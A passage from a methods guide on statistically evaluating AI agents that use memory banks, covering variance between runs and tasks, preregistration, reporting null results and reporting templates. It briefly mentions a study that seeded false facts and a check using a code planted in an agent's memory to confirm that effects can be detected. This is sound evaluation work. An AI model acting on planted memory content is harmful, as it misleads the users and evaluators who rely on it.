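McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap treat the weights and the memory bank as fixed. They show whether this bank helps on tasks like these, but not whether the method would produce another bank as good. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separates these sources of error in a study of small game-playing networks. Adapted to an agent tested on a fixed set of tasks, the variance of an average effect is

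$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run} \times \text{task}}}{Rn} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attempt}}}{Rnk},$$

where $R$ is the number of complete runs, $n$ the number of tasks, and $k$ the number of attempts per task. The three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances between runs, between runs on particular tasks, and between attempts with the same weights and memory. More tasks shrink only the second and third terms. If the effect has a standard deviation of four points between runs, three runs leave a standard error of at least 2.3 points however many tasks the test has.

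The opposite mistake is to run the same tasks many times and ignore how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent are enough to detect a two-point improvement, given the typical spread they measured, but this applies only to those 500 issues. An agent that always solved the same 52 of 100 tasks would have no variation between runs, but its score on another 100 could easily differ by several points.

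A simple way to include variation between runs is to calculate the interaction once per run and estimate the standard error from the spread of those results. Suppose three runs give −1, 4 and 9 points. The average is 4 and the standard error is 2.9. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way instead of two, from −8 to +16. Six runs with the same spread would give an interval from about −1 to +9.

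Runs that share conditions, such as a random seed, provide less information than the same number of independent runs. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* tested five models with each random seed, which also set the topic and the false fact. Results from the same seed were similar, so the 45 runs provided only as much information as 12 independent ones.

Memory runs are often affordable. Ye and colleagues estimate that one pass through all 812 WebArena tasks with GPT-5-mini costs about $25, and they expect memory to add little to that cost. When they added three more runs with and without ReasoningBank, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Training costs more, so an evaluator may have to accept fewer runs and claim only large effects.

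### Registering the main comparison

The four cells, several task orders and a few placebo memories allow dozens of comparisons. If an evaluator makes ten independent comparisons and nothing has any effect, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 40%. The evaluator should therefore choose one primary comparison before the test and publish the choice with a date. The primary comparison would be the interaction for a claim that training teaches an agent to use its notes, and $S(1,1) - S(1,0)$ for a decision about removing the bank.

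The plan should also give the smallest effect worth detecting, the numbers of runs and tasks, the statistical test, and the rules for excluding failed runs. It should include a power calculation, because registration can't make up for a test that is too small, as the robot-arm study showed. Evaluators can report other comparisons as exploratory results, preferably corrected for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes software that applies such corrections to every pair of models, so that an evaluator can't correct only for the comparisons that look interesting.

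Reveron-Fonseca also sealed a set of 64 new maps until the analysis plan was final. The software recorded a hash of the plan when it opened the maps and would not open them again if the plan had changed. An evaluator can do the same with test tasks.

### Reporting a null result

A p-value above 0.05 does not show that memory has no effect, but the confidence interval can still rule out some effect sizes. The interval for ReasoningBank's gain on WebArena, calculated back from the six-run p-value of 0.07, is about zero to three points. It covers variation between runs on those tasks in the default order. In that setting, a small gain is possible but a seven-point gain is unlikely.

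To claim that two conditions are practically equal, the evaluator has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter. If that is three points, the whole interval for the difference must lie between −3 and +3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance and also compares two samples from the same model. The equivalent check for an agent is to run one cell twice and see that the analysis finds no effect. Testing whether the analysis can detect a known effect, such as that of a code planted in the memory, guards against missing a real one.

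A useful report of a null result would read like this (the numbers are invented): "Memory changed the success rate by +2 points (95% interval −8 to +12). The test could not rule out a gain of 10 points."

### A reporting template

The first table is for the results. The numbers are invented, and each interval should cover variation between both tasks and runs.

| | No memory | With memory | Memory gain (95% interval) |
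|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 30% | 42% | +12 (7 to 17) |
| Trained weights | 45% | 52% | +7 (2 to 12) |
| Training gain (95% interval) | +15 (9 to 21) | +10 (4 to 16) | Interaction: −5 (−12 to +2) |

The second lists what a reader needs to interpret them.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Primary comparison | The comparison, smallest effect of interest, planned power, registration date and any later changes |
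| Cells | Model, weights, prompt and harness for each cell, plus any placebo or retry baseline |
| Tasks | Number, source, groups of related tasks, and whether every cell used the same ones |
| Runs | Complete training runs and memory builds, attempts per task, failed runs, and the score from every run |
| Orders | Order of practice tasks and, for a growing memory, test tasks; results for each order |
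| Budgets | Practice attempts, feedback, step limit, tokens per task, and the cost of training and building the memory |
| Memory snapshot | Frozen or growing, number of items, who wrote them, retrieval settings, and a hash for each version |
| Intervals | Method, level, and whether it resampled tasks, runs or both |
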